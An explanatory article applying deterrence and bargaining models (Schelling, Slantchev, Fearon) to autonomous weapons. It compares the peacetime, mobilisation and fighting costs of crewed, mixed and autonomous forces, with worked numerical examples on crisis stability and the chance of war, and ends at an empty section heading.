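# How autonomous weapons change mobilisation costs and crisis stability in deterrence models

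## What are mobilisation cost, fighting cost and crisis stability?

Deterrence is the attempt to stop another state from attacking by convincing it that an attack would cost more than it is worth. Since the 1960s, when the economist Thomas Schelling began to treat war as a form of bargaining, scholars have studied deterrence with models. These are simplified games in which two states make demands, move forces, back down or fight, each choosing whatever it expects to serve it best. Costs in these games affect which threats an opponent will believe and when an attack looks worthwhile. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, may change those costs.

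### A promise to a distant state

In a simple example, a large state, the challenger, wants a province of its smaller neighbour. A powerful state across an ocean, the defender, has promised to go to war if anyone attacks the small one. This is extended deterrence: deterring an attack on another state by threatening to come to its defence. Such promises are hard to make believable. An American promise to defend California needs no proof, as Slantchev (2005) observes in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, following Schelling, but most commitments do. The challenger doubts the defender's resolve, meaning its willingness to fight rather than concede. Because the challenger cannot observe resolve directly, it watches what the defender's leaders do.

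Suppose the challenger moves an army to the border and demands the province. The defender can give up the province or send forces. If it sends them, the challenger sees what has arrived and either drops the demand or attacks.

### Who pays, and when

Peacetime cost is what a state pays to build, staff, train and maintain a force before any crisis. The defender pays for ships, pilots, barracks and spare parts even in quiet years, and the challenger does the same for its own army. Some of the money may go to a tripwire force, a small force that is too weak to win but whose loss would draw its state into the war. A few hundred of the defender's soldiers in the province would not stop an invasion, but the challenger would have to kill or capture them to get through.

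Mobilisation cost, written *m* in the models, is what a state pays during a crisis to make forces ready and move them, whether or not war follows. Slantchev's *Military Threats* lists steps such as putting forces on alert, recalling reservists, dispatching the navy and deploying troops. Each side pays for its own steps when it takes them. If the defender ships a division across the ocean and the challenger then backs down, the defender does not get the money back. If the defender ships the division and then backs down itself, it loses both the money and the disputed province, and would have done better to concede at the start.

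A state bears its fighting cost, *c*, only if war occurs. The cost is what the state loses in lives, equipment, money, damage at home and political support, measured against the value of the thing in dispute. In *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?*, an introduction for military readers, Johnson (2026) also includes psychological trauma, disease, displacement and hunger. The small state would suffer most of the destruction, because the war would happen on its land, but the defender's choice to fight depends largely on the defender's own losses. Since losses are measured against the stakes, ten thousand deaths are a lower fighting cost for a challenger that regards the province as part of its homeland than for a defender whose voters care little about it.

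Because war is costly for both sides, there is normally a bargaining range, the set of settlements that both prefer to war. For example, the challenger might accept a lease on a port and leave the rest of the province alone. Wars still happen, sometimes because states misjudge each other and sometimes because of a commitment problem, in which a settlement both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. If the port would give the challenger a base from which to seize everything else next year, the small state has reason to refuse the lease.

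Costs can also convey information. A sunk-cost signal shows resolve because it is expensive whatever happens next. Pure cases are rare, and the nearest Slantchev suggests is a military exercise far from the likely war zone. A tied-hands signal shows resolve because it makes backing down worse relative to fighting, as when a president draws a public line and would look weak for abandoning it. Johnson gives the example of Barack Obama's 2012 warning over chemical weapons in Syria. Syrian forces used them a year later, the United States took no military action, and critics said the administration looked weak. Sending troops to the disputed province is both kinds of signal, because the money cannot be recovered and the troops raise the defender's chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive relative to retreat.

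### Crewed, remotely operated and autonomous systems

The defender chooses what to put on the ships. A crewed system, such as a tank or an ordinary fighter jet, has people aboard. A remotely operated system has no one aboard, and a person directs its attacks from a distance. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A force mix is the share of each type in a force.

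The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the definition depends on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on the machine's sophistication. The Pentagon has two further categories. With a human-supervised weapon ("human on the loop"), an operator can watch and halt an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon ("human in the loop"), such as some guided missiles, engages only targets that an operator has selected. For counting costs, a human-supervised weapon is autonomous because it attacks unless somebody steps in, and a semi-autonomous drone belongs with the remotely operated systems because a person picked the target. Usage elsewhere is looser. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains of a general failure to agree on what "autonomous weapons"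 means, and Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cautions that the "loop" labels are not universally agreed legal classifications.

People remain involved in all of these cases. US policy still requires a human to assess the operational environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own, according to a companion note from the Congressional Research Service (2026). Even with an autonomous force, the defender's government would have to decide whether to go to war.

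### What is in service in late 2026

Remotely operated drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Both armies routinely use "last-mile autonomy", in which an operator designates a target and software steers the final seconds even if jamming cuts the radio link, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Weapons that choose their own targets are still rare. A swarm of ten killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in about 2024, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone without a radio link chose a target in Zaporizhzhia, probably propane tanks at a petrol station, missed it and killed three civilians. By August 2026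 the monitoring project Autonomous Weapons Watch had seen no weapon in routine service that ran the whole sequence from detection to strike by itself, according to Vesti.bg's *ООН настоява за ограничения на автономните оръжия*. American officials have not publicly confirmed developing such weapons, but they plan large uncrewed forces. The US Air Force intends to have at least 500 uncrewed combat aircraft by 2032, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026), although it describes the first two it received as semi-autonomous. The US Army wants to field autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term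 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. China's military is building prototypes that can identify and strike targets, judging by the procurement requests that Hiebert discusses in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

### When evidence about drones applies to autonomous weapons

Few autonomous weapons are in use, so much of the evidence from surveys, wargames and battlefields concerns remotely operated drones. A finding about drones also applies to autonomous weapons when it comes from something the two share, mainly that nobody is aboard. If voters mind losing a drone less than losing a jet because no pilot died, they should feel the same about losing an autonomous aircraft.

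It also carries over when an opponent cannot tell the two apart. Hindustan Times points out that a drone with last-mile autonomy and one that chooses its own target can look the same from a distance, because they can have the same airframe, camera and computer. Investigators learned what the Zaporizhzhia drone had done by reading the unencrypted module in its wreckage. A challenger watching the defender's drones approach would have to respond to both kinds in the same way, unless the defender had announced which kind they were and the challenger believed it.

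Evidence from remotely piloted drones does not carry over to autonomous weapons when the result depends on the operator. Remote operators need training and pay. An enemy can jam their radio links or find their position, and they can call off an attack when something looks wrong. An autonomous weapon that flies without a link avoids the jamming, but nobody can call off its attack. Studies of how many people a drone unit needs, or of how a confrontation cools when an operator turns back, are therefore weak guidance for a force without operators. Surveys about piloted drones also don't measure how the public feels about machines that choose whom to kill.

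### Crisis stability and what it is not

Both armies are now in place at the border. A side's first-strike advantage is how much more likely it is to win if it attacks first than if it is attacked first. Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis has reason to attack first.

The two are connected through what each side expects of the other. Slantchev describes a state facing an ultimatum that would rather wait if it puts the chance of being attacked below one half, and would rather strike if it puts the chance above. News about the opponent can therefore move it from waiting to attacking without any change in its aims, and the opponent may be making the same calculation. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell 2014, first printed in 1989) re-examines this reasoning, in which a pre-emptive attack may look like the least bad option when going first helps and war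 already seems likely enough, even against an enemy able to retaliate terribly. Some of the games Powell studied stay completely stable despite first-strike advantages, so an advantage in going first is not enough by itself to make a crisis unstable.

Governments add to the confusion by using the phrase "strategic stability", often without defining it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted. The phrase can mean anything from the absence of incentives to strike first to harmonious relations between states.

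Crisis stability differs from the overall probability of war, which also depends on how often challenges arise and on whether a state prefers fighting to backing down. It also differs from deterrence success, the chance that the challenger leaves the province alone to begin with. Two worked examples by Slantchev show how the three differ. In his model the defender itself holds the disputed territory, does not know how badly the challenger wants it, and must decide how much to mobilise before the challenger does. He sets the military technology so that attacking first is slightly worse than waiting, so neither side has reason to pre-empt. The two examples differ only in the challenger's fighting cost, measured on a scale where 1 is the most the challenger could value the territory.

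| Outcome in Slantchev's examples | Challenger's fighting cost 0.35 | Challenger's fighting cost 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger leaves the territory alone | 33% | 36% |
| Challenger mobilises, defender concedes | 67% | 45% |
| War | 0% | 19% |

When the challenger's fighting cost becomes low, the defender mobilises more than three times as much, which deters slightly more challengers at the outset. Yet the probability of war rises from zero to 19%, or to 30% once the challenger has mobilised. The challengers who fight want the territory enough to go to war, but not enough to pay for a force that would make the defender give up. Neither side gains from striking first in either example. These figures come from settings that Slantchev chose and are not estimates for any real crisis, but they show that deterrence can improve while war becomes more likely and the incentive to strike first does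 not change.

In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024), an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply lowers the probability of conventional war, because states avoid a small war that could easily become a nuclear one. Removing that incentive would improve crisis stability but might lead to more conventional wars.

Now suppose the defender replaces much of its division with machines. Fewer of its people would die in a war over somebody else's province, so the challenger has less reason to expect it to back down, and the defender's promise to the small state becomes easier to believe. But the challenger can buy machines too, and may then fight for a province it would not have risked ten thousand soldiers to take. Machines on either side may also do better when they attack first. Models and evidence are needed to determine which of these effects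 is larger, and for what kinds of force and dispute.

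## Which costs fall when machines replace crews, and which do not?

The defender could answer the challenger with three kinds of force. A crewed force consists of soldiers, tanks and piloted jets. A mixed force keeps many of these and adds remotely operated drones and perhaps some autonomous aircraft. A mostly autonomous force is a stock of machines, plus the people who store, move, repair and launch them. Both armies in Ukraine already fight with mixed forces. No state has a mostly autonomous force, so estimates of its costs must rely on prices, designs and experience with remotely operated drones.

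The table follows the order in which the defender would meet the costs, from peacetime through mobilisation to war.

| Cost | Crewed force | Mixed force | Mostly autonomous force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement (peacetime) | Few, expensive platforms | Often higher at first, because new machines join the old ones | Low per machine, possibly high in total |
| Training and upkeep (peacetime) | Constant practice for crews | Practice for crews and for drone operators | Low if machines sit in storage, much higher if they fly daily |
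| Call-up (mobilisation) | Many reservists leave their jobs | Fewer combat crews, more operators | Mainly technicians, drivers and guards |
| Transport and readiness (mobilisation) | People, vehicles and supplies cross the ocean | Some operators stay at home | Machines, fuel and munitions still cross, unless already in place |
| Losses in battle (fighting) | Lives and equipment | Fewer lives, more equipment | Mostly equipment |
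| Damage at home (fighting) | Depends on the enemy's weapons | The same | The same |
| Political cost (fighting) | High if many die for a distant province | Lower | Lowest at the start, less certain in a long war |

### Buying the machines

A combat aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, so it can be lighter and cheaper. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports a January 2026 estimate by researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation. They estimated that a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, costs about 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the XQ-58 Valkyrie, a small experimental American jet.

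The gap is smaller at American prices. The US Air Force is buying collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, as secretary of the Air Force, said they should cost around $25 million each, according to Shephard Media's *Focus on economy over capability highlights the cost imperative for CCA success*. An F-35 costs about $80 million, a little over three times as much. One F-35 with two uncrewed escorts would cost about $130 million, against $240 million for three F-35s, and would put one pilot at risk instead of three. The 500 uncrewed combat aircraft that the Air Force intends to have by 2032 would cost $12.5 billion at Kendall's price.

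The $25 million is a target, and fighter programmes have a poor record of meeting targets. Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, observed that the price of fighters rises so steadily with each generation that the whole defence budget would eventually buy a single aircraft. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, attributes the growth partly to mergers among defence firms, contracts that reimburse a company's costs plus a fee, and the way the Pentagon sets its requirements. None of these causes depends on having a pilot, so all of them could make uncrewed aircraft expensive too. The Air Force set the goal of breaking the upward trend in aircraft costs for one early project, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, which also describes a very large increase in funding in the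 spring of 2024.

How long the machines last matters as much as what they cost. If an $80 million jet serves for 30 years and a $25 million uncrewed one for ten, the jet costs about $2.7 million per year of service and the uncrewed aircraft $2.5 million, so most of the threefold price advantage disappears. These lifetimes are invented, and nobody yet knows the real ones. *Ready Player None*, a report from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, surveyed opinion on both the cost ratio and the service life of collaborative combat aircraft, then calculated life-cycle costs for six scenarios running to fiscal year 2045.

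One-way attack drones are far cheaper than any of these aircraft. A Shahed-136, the long-range drone that Russia uses against Ukrainian infrastructure, costs roughly $30,000 to $50,000, against more than $1 million for a Kalibr cruise missile, according to Taran, who heads a Ukrainian training centre for drone operators. A Lancet, a smaller Russian drone that circles before it dives on a target, costs $30,000 to $35,000. Open-source trackers counted about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to the middle of 2024, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College. The drones used in those strikes cost less than $100 million in total, about the price of four collaborative combat aircraft, and many of their targets were worth millions each. The full cost was higher, since the trackers counted strikes and not launches. A person normally picks the target for both weapons,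 but an autonomous version should cost about as much, since the price mostly reflects the small airframe.

Lower unit prices do not guarantee lower total spending. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) pointed out that costlier military systems could have done everything that cheap commercial drones do in Ukraine. Because the drones were cheap, both armies could build much larger stocks and use them everywhere. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, explains this pattern with Jevons's paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. When precise strikes become cheap, armies find many more uses for them, and Davis expects production to accelerate. A defender that buys drones to save money may spend as much as before and own far more weapons.

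### Training and upkeep

Pilots lose their skills if they don't fly, so a crewed air force pays for fuel, repairs and instructors every year. Autonomous aircraft need no practice. RAND researchers suggest that an air force could treat them more like missiles, storing them for years and testing them occasionally.

Remotely operated forces do not get this saving, as the US Air Force found with the MQ-9 Reaper. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that each Reaper crew has two people, a pilot and a sensor operator who controls the cameras. In 2015 the Air Force set a minimum of ten crews for each round-the-clock patrol, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Air Force: Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots*. Keeping a Reaper on patrol around the clock therefore takes at least twenty operators.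 A separate GAO audit found that the Air Force's requirement for drone pilots had grown by 76% since fiscal year 2013, while its requirement for fighter pilots had stayed about the same.

The Air Force struggled to find those people. From 2016 onwards it had fewer Reaper operators than it had authorised, and officials worried about losing sensor operators to well-paid private jobs, so it offered them bonuses to stay. Its training course had grown from 49 days to 83, but it still calculated how many instructors it needed from the 49-day version, and it was short of instructors even by that count. For a while it shortened the course to cope. The Air Force had also kept the Reaper units at a constant surge since 2007, with no set periods for rest and training until it adopted a new policy in 2017.

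Software that chose targets and flew the aircraft would replace the twenty operators, but not the mechanics, the armourers or the people who collect and interpret intelligence. The absence of operators is the main difference between an autonomous and a remotely operated force in peacetime. Fewer figures exist for the remaining staff. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) estimated savings from staffing uncrewed aircraft differently but left maintenance and intelligence staff for later studies. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the Pentagon will have to change its training, personnel and facilities to benefit from drones.

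The best official comparison of running costs covers two large surveillance aircraft, the uncrewed RQ-4 Global Hawk and the crewed P-8 patrol plane. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for the US Congress, found that recurring costs such as fuel, staff and maintenance were 38% lower per flying hour for the RQ-4. In CBO's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, the advantage shrinks to 17% once the cost of buying the aircraft is included. The RQ-4 was cheaper to buy, at an average of $239 million against $307 million, according to Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021). But CBO expected each RQ-4 to have a shorter life, which made its purchase cost per flying hour higher.

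Some of the saving that people attribute to removing the crew comes from uncrewed aircraft being small. The Reaper and its predecessor, the Predator, cost roughly $5,000 or less per flying hour, while the E-8, a crewed radar plane built from an airliner, cost about $100,000. But the RC-26, a small crewed propeller plane, was in the same low range as the drones.

A surveillance aircraft has to fly all year to be useful, so it can't be kept in storage. An autonomous fighter or attack drone might fly only in a war, which makes RAND's suggestion of missile-like storage more plausible for weapons than for the aircraft CBO studied. It is most plausible for single-use weapons. A reusable aircraft needs people trained to land it, collect it and prepare it for the next flight, and they must be paid for decades even if it never fights. If combat flights are rare, a single-use weapon can be cheaper.

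### Calling up, moving and making ready

A defender with a crewed force begins to incur mobilisation costs when the challenger's army reaches the border. It may have to call up reservists and pay them, while their employers do without them. Israel's military said in October 2023 that it had called up 300,000 reservists within two days, in a country of fewer than ten million people. A call-up on that scale costs more each week that the crisis continues.

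A mixed force changes who is called up more than it reduces their number. Taran writes that Ukrainian assault units are now expected to include dedicated drone operators and that every soldier will probably need some drone training. The operators have joined the assault units without replacing them. A mostly autonomous force would call up fewer people, mainly technicians, drivers, guards and staff officers. Someone would also have to approve each deployment, as US policy requires.

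Keeping operators at a distance reduces the cost of transport. The Reaper crews in GAO's audit fought from bases inside the United States, so the Air Force did not have to house and feed them abroad. The aircraft still needed airfields closer to their targets, with mechanics to launch and recover them. The defender in the example is across an ocean from the disputed province. With a mostly autonomous force, it would not have to ship a division's worth of soldiers and their food, beds and hospitals, but it would still have to ship the machines, fuel and munitions. Small drones like the Lancet have short ranges, so people and trucks would have to bring them near the front.

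Storing the machines in the province beforehand would avoid most of that journey. But it would require warehouses, guards and the small state's permission in peacetime, and the warehouses would be targets. Longer-range drones and missiles are making logistics bases and command posts more vulnerable, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Buy Our Way Out*. In the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian missiles struck American bases in the Gulf and destroyed an E-3 Sentry, a crewed radar aircraft that cost about $300 million. The United States has only 15 left, and a replacement is years away. Uncrewed aircraft on the same airfield would be exposed to the same missiles. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* describes a RAND recommendation that the US military explore cheap uncrewed combat aircraft that need no runway. Such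 aircraft would reduce the dependence on large bases but not end it.

Machines have the clearest advantage in the readiness part of mobilisation costs. A reserve tank crew that has not trained together for a year needs time on a range before it can fight, while a stored drone needs a battery or fuel, a software update and a warhead. But nobody can be sure a machine will work after years in storage, and a fault in one may be present in every copy. Regular testing finds such faults but uses up part of the saving.

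Mobilisation and fighting costs may therefore fall by different amounts, and it matters which one falls. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation using a game-theoretic model, concludes that the United States should lower its mobilisation costs rather than the economic costs of fighting.

### Paying earlier

Replacing crews with machines substitutes capital for labour, which moves spending from the crisis into peacetime. A state pays for much of a crewed force's labour during the crisis, by calling up reservists and paying soldiers extra to go abroad, but it has to buy an autonomous force's machines and software years ahead.

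A simple sum shows when this saves money. Let *p* be the peacetime cost per year, and count *m* and *c* in money, for one crisis and one war. Over *T* years with *k* crises, of which *w* become wars, the state pays:

total = *T* × *p* + *k* × *m* + *w* × *c*

In an invented example, a defender's crewed force costs $2 billion a year and $1 billion to mobilise, while an autonomous replacement costs $2.1 billion a year and $0.2 billion to mobilise. Over ten years with one crisis and no war, the crewed force costs $21 billion and the autonomous force $21.2 billion. With two crises, the totals are $22 billion and $21.4 billion. The autonomous force costs less overall if crises come more often than once every eight years on average, and more if they are rarer. In either case, mobilising it in a crisis costs one-fifth as much, because the government has already spent more in peacetime.

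A state that pays for its weapons early also risks buying the wrong ones for the next war. Soldiers can learn a new tactic in weeks, but a warehouse of drones built for last year's jamming may be useless. Davis uses a term from evolutionary biology, the Red Queen effect, for each side's need to keep changing just to stay level with the other. Rapid change raises *p* because the state has to replace or update its stock before using it. In Ukraine, both armies can afford constant replacement because they use up their drones at once, but a defender at peace would be discarding unused ones.

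### Losses in battle

Once war starts, replacing crews saves lives in proportion to the number of people it takes out of danger, but equipment losses are likely to go up. CBO found that uncrewed surveillance aircraft flew about twice as many hours a year as crewed ones and that the services lost them at a considerably higher rate. CBO's figures don't separate the possible reasons. A pilot on board may save a failing aircraft, and commanders may send a drone where they would not send a person. That is often the purpose of having one, since CBO considers drones well suited to particularly dangerous settings.

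RAND's researchers use Lanchester's square law to illustrate how many machines a state might have to lose. Under this law, which dates from the First World War, a force's fighting strength equals the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force can concentrate its fire. In the example that ScienceBlog retells, 300 advanced jets, each nine times as lethal as its opponent, meet 950 cheaper ones. The advanced jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheaper ones have 950², or 902,500, so the cheaper side wins. The ninefold advantage comes from 1945, when the German Me 262 jet held roughly that edge over the American P-51, and the researchers think it is probably near the limit of what quality can achieve against a capable enemy.

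According to the equations, the winner, which has the cheaper aircraft, ends the battle with about 304 of them, the square root of the difference between the two strengths. It has lost 646. If the price ratio is 4.7, those 646 aircraft are worth about 137 of the jets they destroyed. The winner has lost more than two-thirds of its fleet, but less than half as much money as its opponent and no pilots. If the expensive jets carried pilots, the opponent may have lost up to 300 pilots.

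The square law assumes that every aircraft can find and fire on any enemy throughout the battle. Aircraft spread over a wide sea, or flying in from different bases, would not all fight at once, so numbers would matter less. RAND's researchers still expect expensive, advanced systems to keep important roles, and any defender who takes their advice would probably have to pay for a mixed force for some years.

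### Damage at home

Replacing a defender's crews with machines does not protect its cities, power stations or trade. Damage to them depends on what the enemy can send, and cheap long-range drones let the enemy send more. Russia can buy at least twenty Shaheds for the price of one Kalibr missile. It uses the drones against warehouses, bridges and electricity substations.

Distance offers less protection than it did. The Houthis in Yemen have attacked ships in the Red Sea using Iranian Shahed technology and their own copies of it, which has cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. It also concludes that a military relying only on expensive systems is likely to lose this exchange, since each cheap drone can force the defender to spend more stopping it than the attacker spent sending it.

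Defences against drones are another peacetime cost. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that equipping one military base with several layers of defence costs $74 million, plus $5 million a year for support. The equipment lasts four to five years. Protecting 100 bases would cost about $7.4 billion upfront and $500 million a year afterwards, or roughly $2 billion a year in all if the systems last five years. Extra guards or operators would add to that. The estimate covers only small drones and military bases, not the power stations and ports that a long-range drone would probably target.

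The small state would gain even less, since the war would still take place on its land. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, asks whether machines will make conflict "costless" in human terms or whether the logic of war will still require human sacrifice. Here, the people living in the disputed province would bear that sacrifice.

### Political cost

For a government defending another country's territory, soldiers' deaths may be the most important cost. Sterbenz and Trager argue in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* that publics have become less tolerant of casualties, which makes it harder for elected leaders to fight, and that autonomous weapons offer a way around this. They contrast the Vietnam War, in which the United States lost 10% of its aerial personnel, with 568 American drone strikes after 2002 in which no pilot died.

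Comparing the air war over North Vietnam with US drone campaigns exaggerates the difference between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. North Vietnam had fighters and missiles, but the people the United States attacked with drones could rarely shoot down an aircraft, so crewed jets on the same missions would have lost few pilots. The comparison does hold for a war against an enemy with strong air defences, such as the challenger, because crewed jets would lose pilots there and drones would not.

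Some of the political cost would remain. Mechanics at forward bases can still be killed, and taxpayers notice the price of a long war. An autonomous weapon that kills civilians, as a Russian drone did in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, could also turn opinion against the government that used it.

### Do machines make war cheap?

*Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* (2019), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, argues that every American decision to send troops into danger carries a political cost, and that robots reduce it by removing the human cost. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak list lower human and material costs as one of six ways AI could lead to war. They judge that none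 of the six is likely to start a major war by itself.

One argument about cost is that drones in Ukraine supplement soldiers and do not replace them. The evidence for this is strong. Ukraine and Russia use more drones than any armies before them, and both still need large numbers of infantry. Drones cause most Russian casualties, so uncrewed weapons have mostly made this war more dangerous for soldiers. CNAS found in early 2024 that drones mattered more for surveillance and targeting than for their own strikes, so much of their value came from helping other weapons and units fight better. But Ukraine is a land war, and soldiers have to occupy the trenches. In a war over a disputed island, fought mainly by sinking ships and shooting down aircraft, machines could do a larger share of the work, and the argument from Ukraine would be weaker.

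Burdette and his co-authors add that large robotic forces are still expensive. The cost depends on which machines the war requires. The 2,800 Lancets cost less than $100 million, but 950 uncrewed jets at Kendall's target price would cost nearly $24 billion, not counting bases, fuel and mechanics. A defender across an ocean needs bigger aircraft that can fly farther, so its machines would be closer to the jets than to the Lancets. The challenger next door could do much more with the cheap ones. Replacing crews may therefore save the challenger more money than it saves the defender.

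They also argue that states that can easily replace their losses may fight for longer. Wars often end when one side runs short of people it is willing to lose, and building machines to replace them can delay that. If machines cut the defender's fighting cost by 40% a month but the war lasts 20 months instead of 12, the defender has saved nothing and has had eight more months of war on its land. No war has yet tested this, because even armies that build drones by the million still run short of soldiers.

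## Does cheaper fighting make war more likely?

Lower losses make a government more willing to fight, but they also give its opponent more reason to offer a deal. Whether war becomes more likely depends on which effect is larger and on what each side knows about the other's costs. The usual starting point is a model by the political scientist James Fearon.

### The bargaining range

War destroys things that both sides value, so Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states do not settle beforehand. In his model, states A and B divide a prize worth 1. In the running example, the prize is the disputed province, A is the challenger, and B is the defender, which for simplicity also acts for the small state. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p* (not a peacetime cost here) and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. War costs them c_A and c_B, measured as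 fractions of the prize, so its expected value is *p* − c_A for A and 1 − *p* − c_B for B.

A prefers any share larger than *p* − c_A to war, and B prefers war only if a deal would leave A with more than *p* + c_B. The bargaining range lies between these two values, and its width is c_A + c_B, the total cost the two sides save by not fighting.

In Fearon's illustration, two people are splitting $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Any split that gives each person between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting. If fighting cost each person $5 instead, it would be worth $45 to each, and only splits that gave each person between $45 and $55 would leave both better off. That range is much narrower, but a deal is still possible.

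Suppose each side knows the other's costs, and A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand. A asks for *p* + c_B, the most that B will give up without a fight, and B accepts. With *p* = 0.5 and both costs at 0.15, A gets 0.65 of the province. If machines cut both costs to 0.05, A gets 0.55. If B made the offer instead, it would give A only *p* − c_A, and the same cut would raise A's share from 0.35 to 0.45. In both cases, lower costs shift the deal against the side making the offer, but no war occurs. Fearon therefore rejects the familiar explanation that states fight when each expects the gains to exceed the costs, because both may expect that and still do better by settling.

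Fearon also assumes that states can divide the prize as finely as they like. If they can't, the range may contain no settlement they can reach. Suppose A can have only nothing, half the province or all of it. With *p* = 0.6 and costs of 0.15 each, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.75 and includes half the province. With costs of 0.05 each, it runs from 0.55 to 0.65 and contains none of the three options. Lower costs then lead to war even though neither side is hiding anything. Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible by nature, since states can add money or concessions on other issues, but he accepts that domestic politics often stops them.

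### One demand and a hidden cost

The defender's leaders know better than the challenger what a war would cost their state, but the challenger cannot find out by asking them. The defender gets better terms if the challenger thinks the cost is low, so every defender would claim to be ready to fight, whatever its true cost. Fearon shows that costless announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because Germany's leaders expected Russia to bluster whether or not it would fight.

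Now suppose B's cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to *C*. Only B knows the true value, while both sides know c_A. This is a simple case of the general model in Fearon's appendix. Finding A's best demand takes four steps.

1. Write the demand as *p* + *d*, so that *d* is what A asks for beyond its chance of winning.
2. B gets 1 − *p* − *d* if it accepts and 1 − *p* − c_B if it fights. It fights when c_B is less than *d*, so the chance of war is *d*/*C*.
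3. A gets *p* + *d* if B accepts and *p* − c_A if B fights. Its average payoff is *p* + *d* − (*d*/*C*)(*d* + c_A).
4. A raises *d* until asking for slightly more no longer pays. That happens when 1 − (2*d* + c_A)/*C* = 0, which gives *d* = (*C* − c_A)/2.

A's best demand is therefore *p* + (*C* − c_A)/2, and the chance of war is ½(1 − c_A/*C*). If c_A is at least *C*, A demands only *p*, which every kind of defender accepts, so there is no war.

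Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, describe the choice of how much to demand as a trade-off between risk and reward. A larger demand brings more if the other side gives way, but makes that less likely. They quote the historian Geoffrey Blainey on Frederick the Great, whose invasion of Austrian Silesia in 1740 led to a war he apparently did not expect.

### Four force mixes

The table applies the formula to crewed and automated forces. The costs are invented for illustration, and the challenger's chance of winning is 0.5 throughout. In the first row, war costs the challenger 15% of the province's value and could cost the defender up to 30%.

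| Force mix | Challenger's cost (c_A) | Defender's maximum cost (*C*) | Challenger's demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides crewed | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.575 | 25% |
| Only the challenger automates | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 42% |
| Both automate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 25% |
| Only the defender automates, in part | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.525 | 12.5% |

When only the challenger automates, it loses less if its demand is refused, so it asks for more and war becomes more likely. When both sides' costs fall by two-thirds, the defender is also readier to fight. The two effects cancel exactly, and the chance of war stays the same. When only the defender cuts its maximum cost of fighting by a third, the challenger asks for less and the chance of war halves. A cut of two-thirds would put the defender's maximum below the challenger's own cost, and the challenger would not risk war.

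In this model, the chance of war depends on the ratio of c_A to *C*, not on the level of either. The ratio could easily change, because machines may cut costs more for a challenger next door than for a defender across an ocean. If the challenger's cost falls by two-thirds and the defender's maximum cost by only one-third, the chance of war rises from 25% to 37.5%.

More frequent wars can also offset the savings from each war costing less. The expected loss per crisis is the chance of war multiplied by its average cost to both sides. With crewed forces, this is about 4.7% of the prize. It is also 4.7% when only the challenger automates, which is a coincidence of these numbers, but the challenger's expected loss drops by 44% and the defender's nearly triples. If both automate, the total drops to 1.6%, because wars are as frequent as with crewed forces and a third as costly.

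### How much depends on the model's simple form

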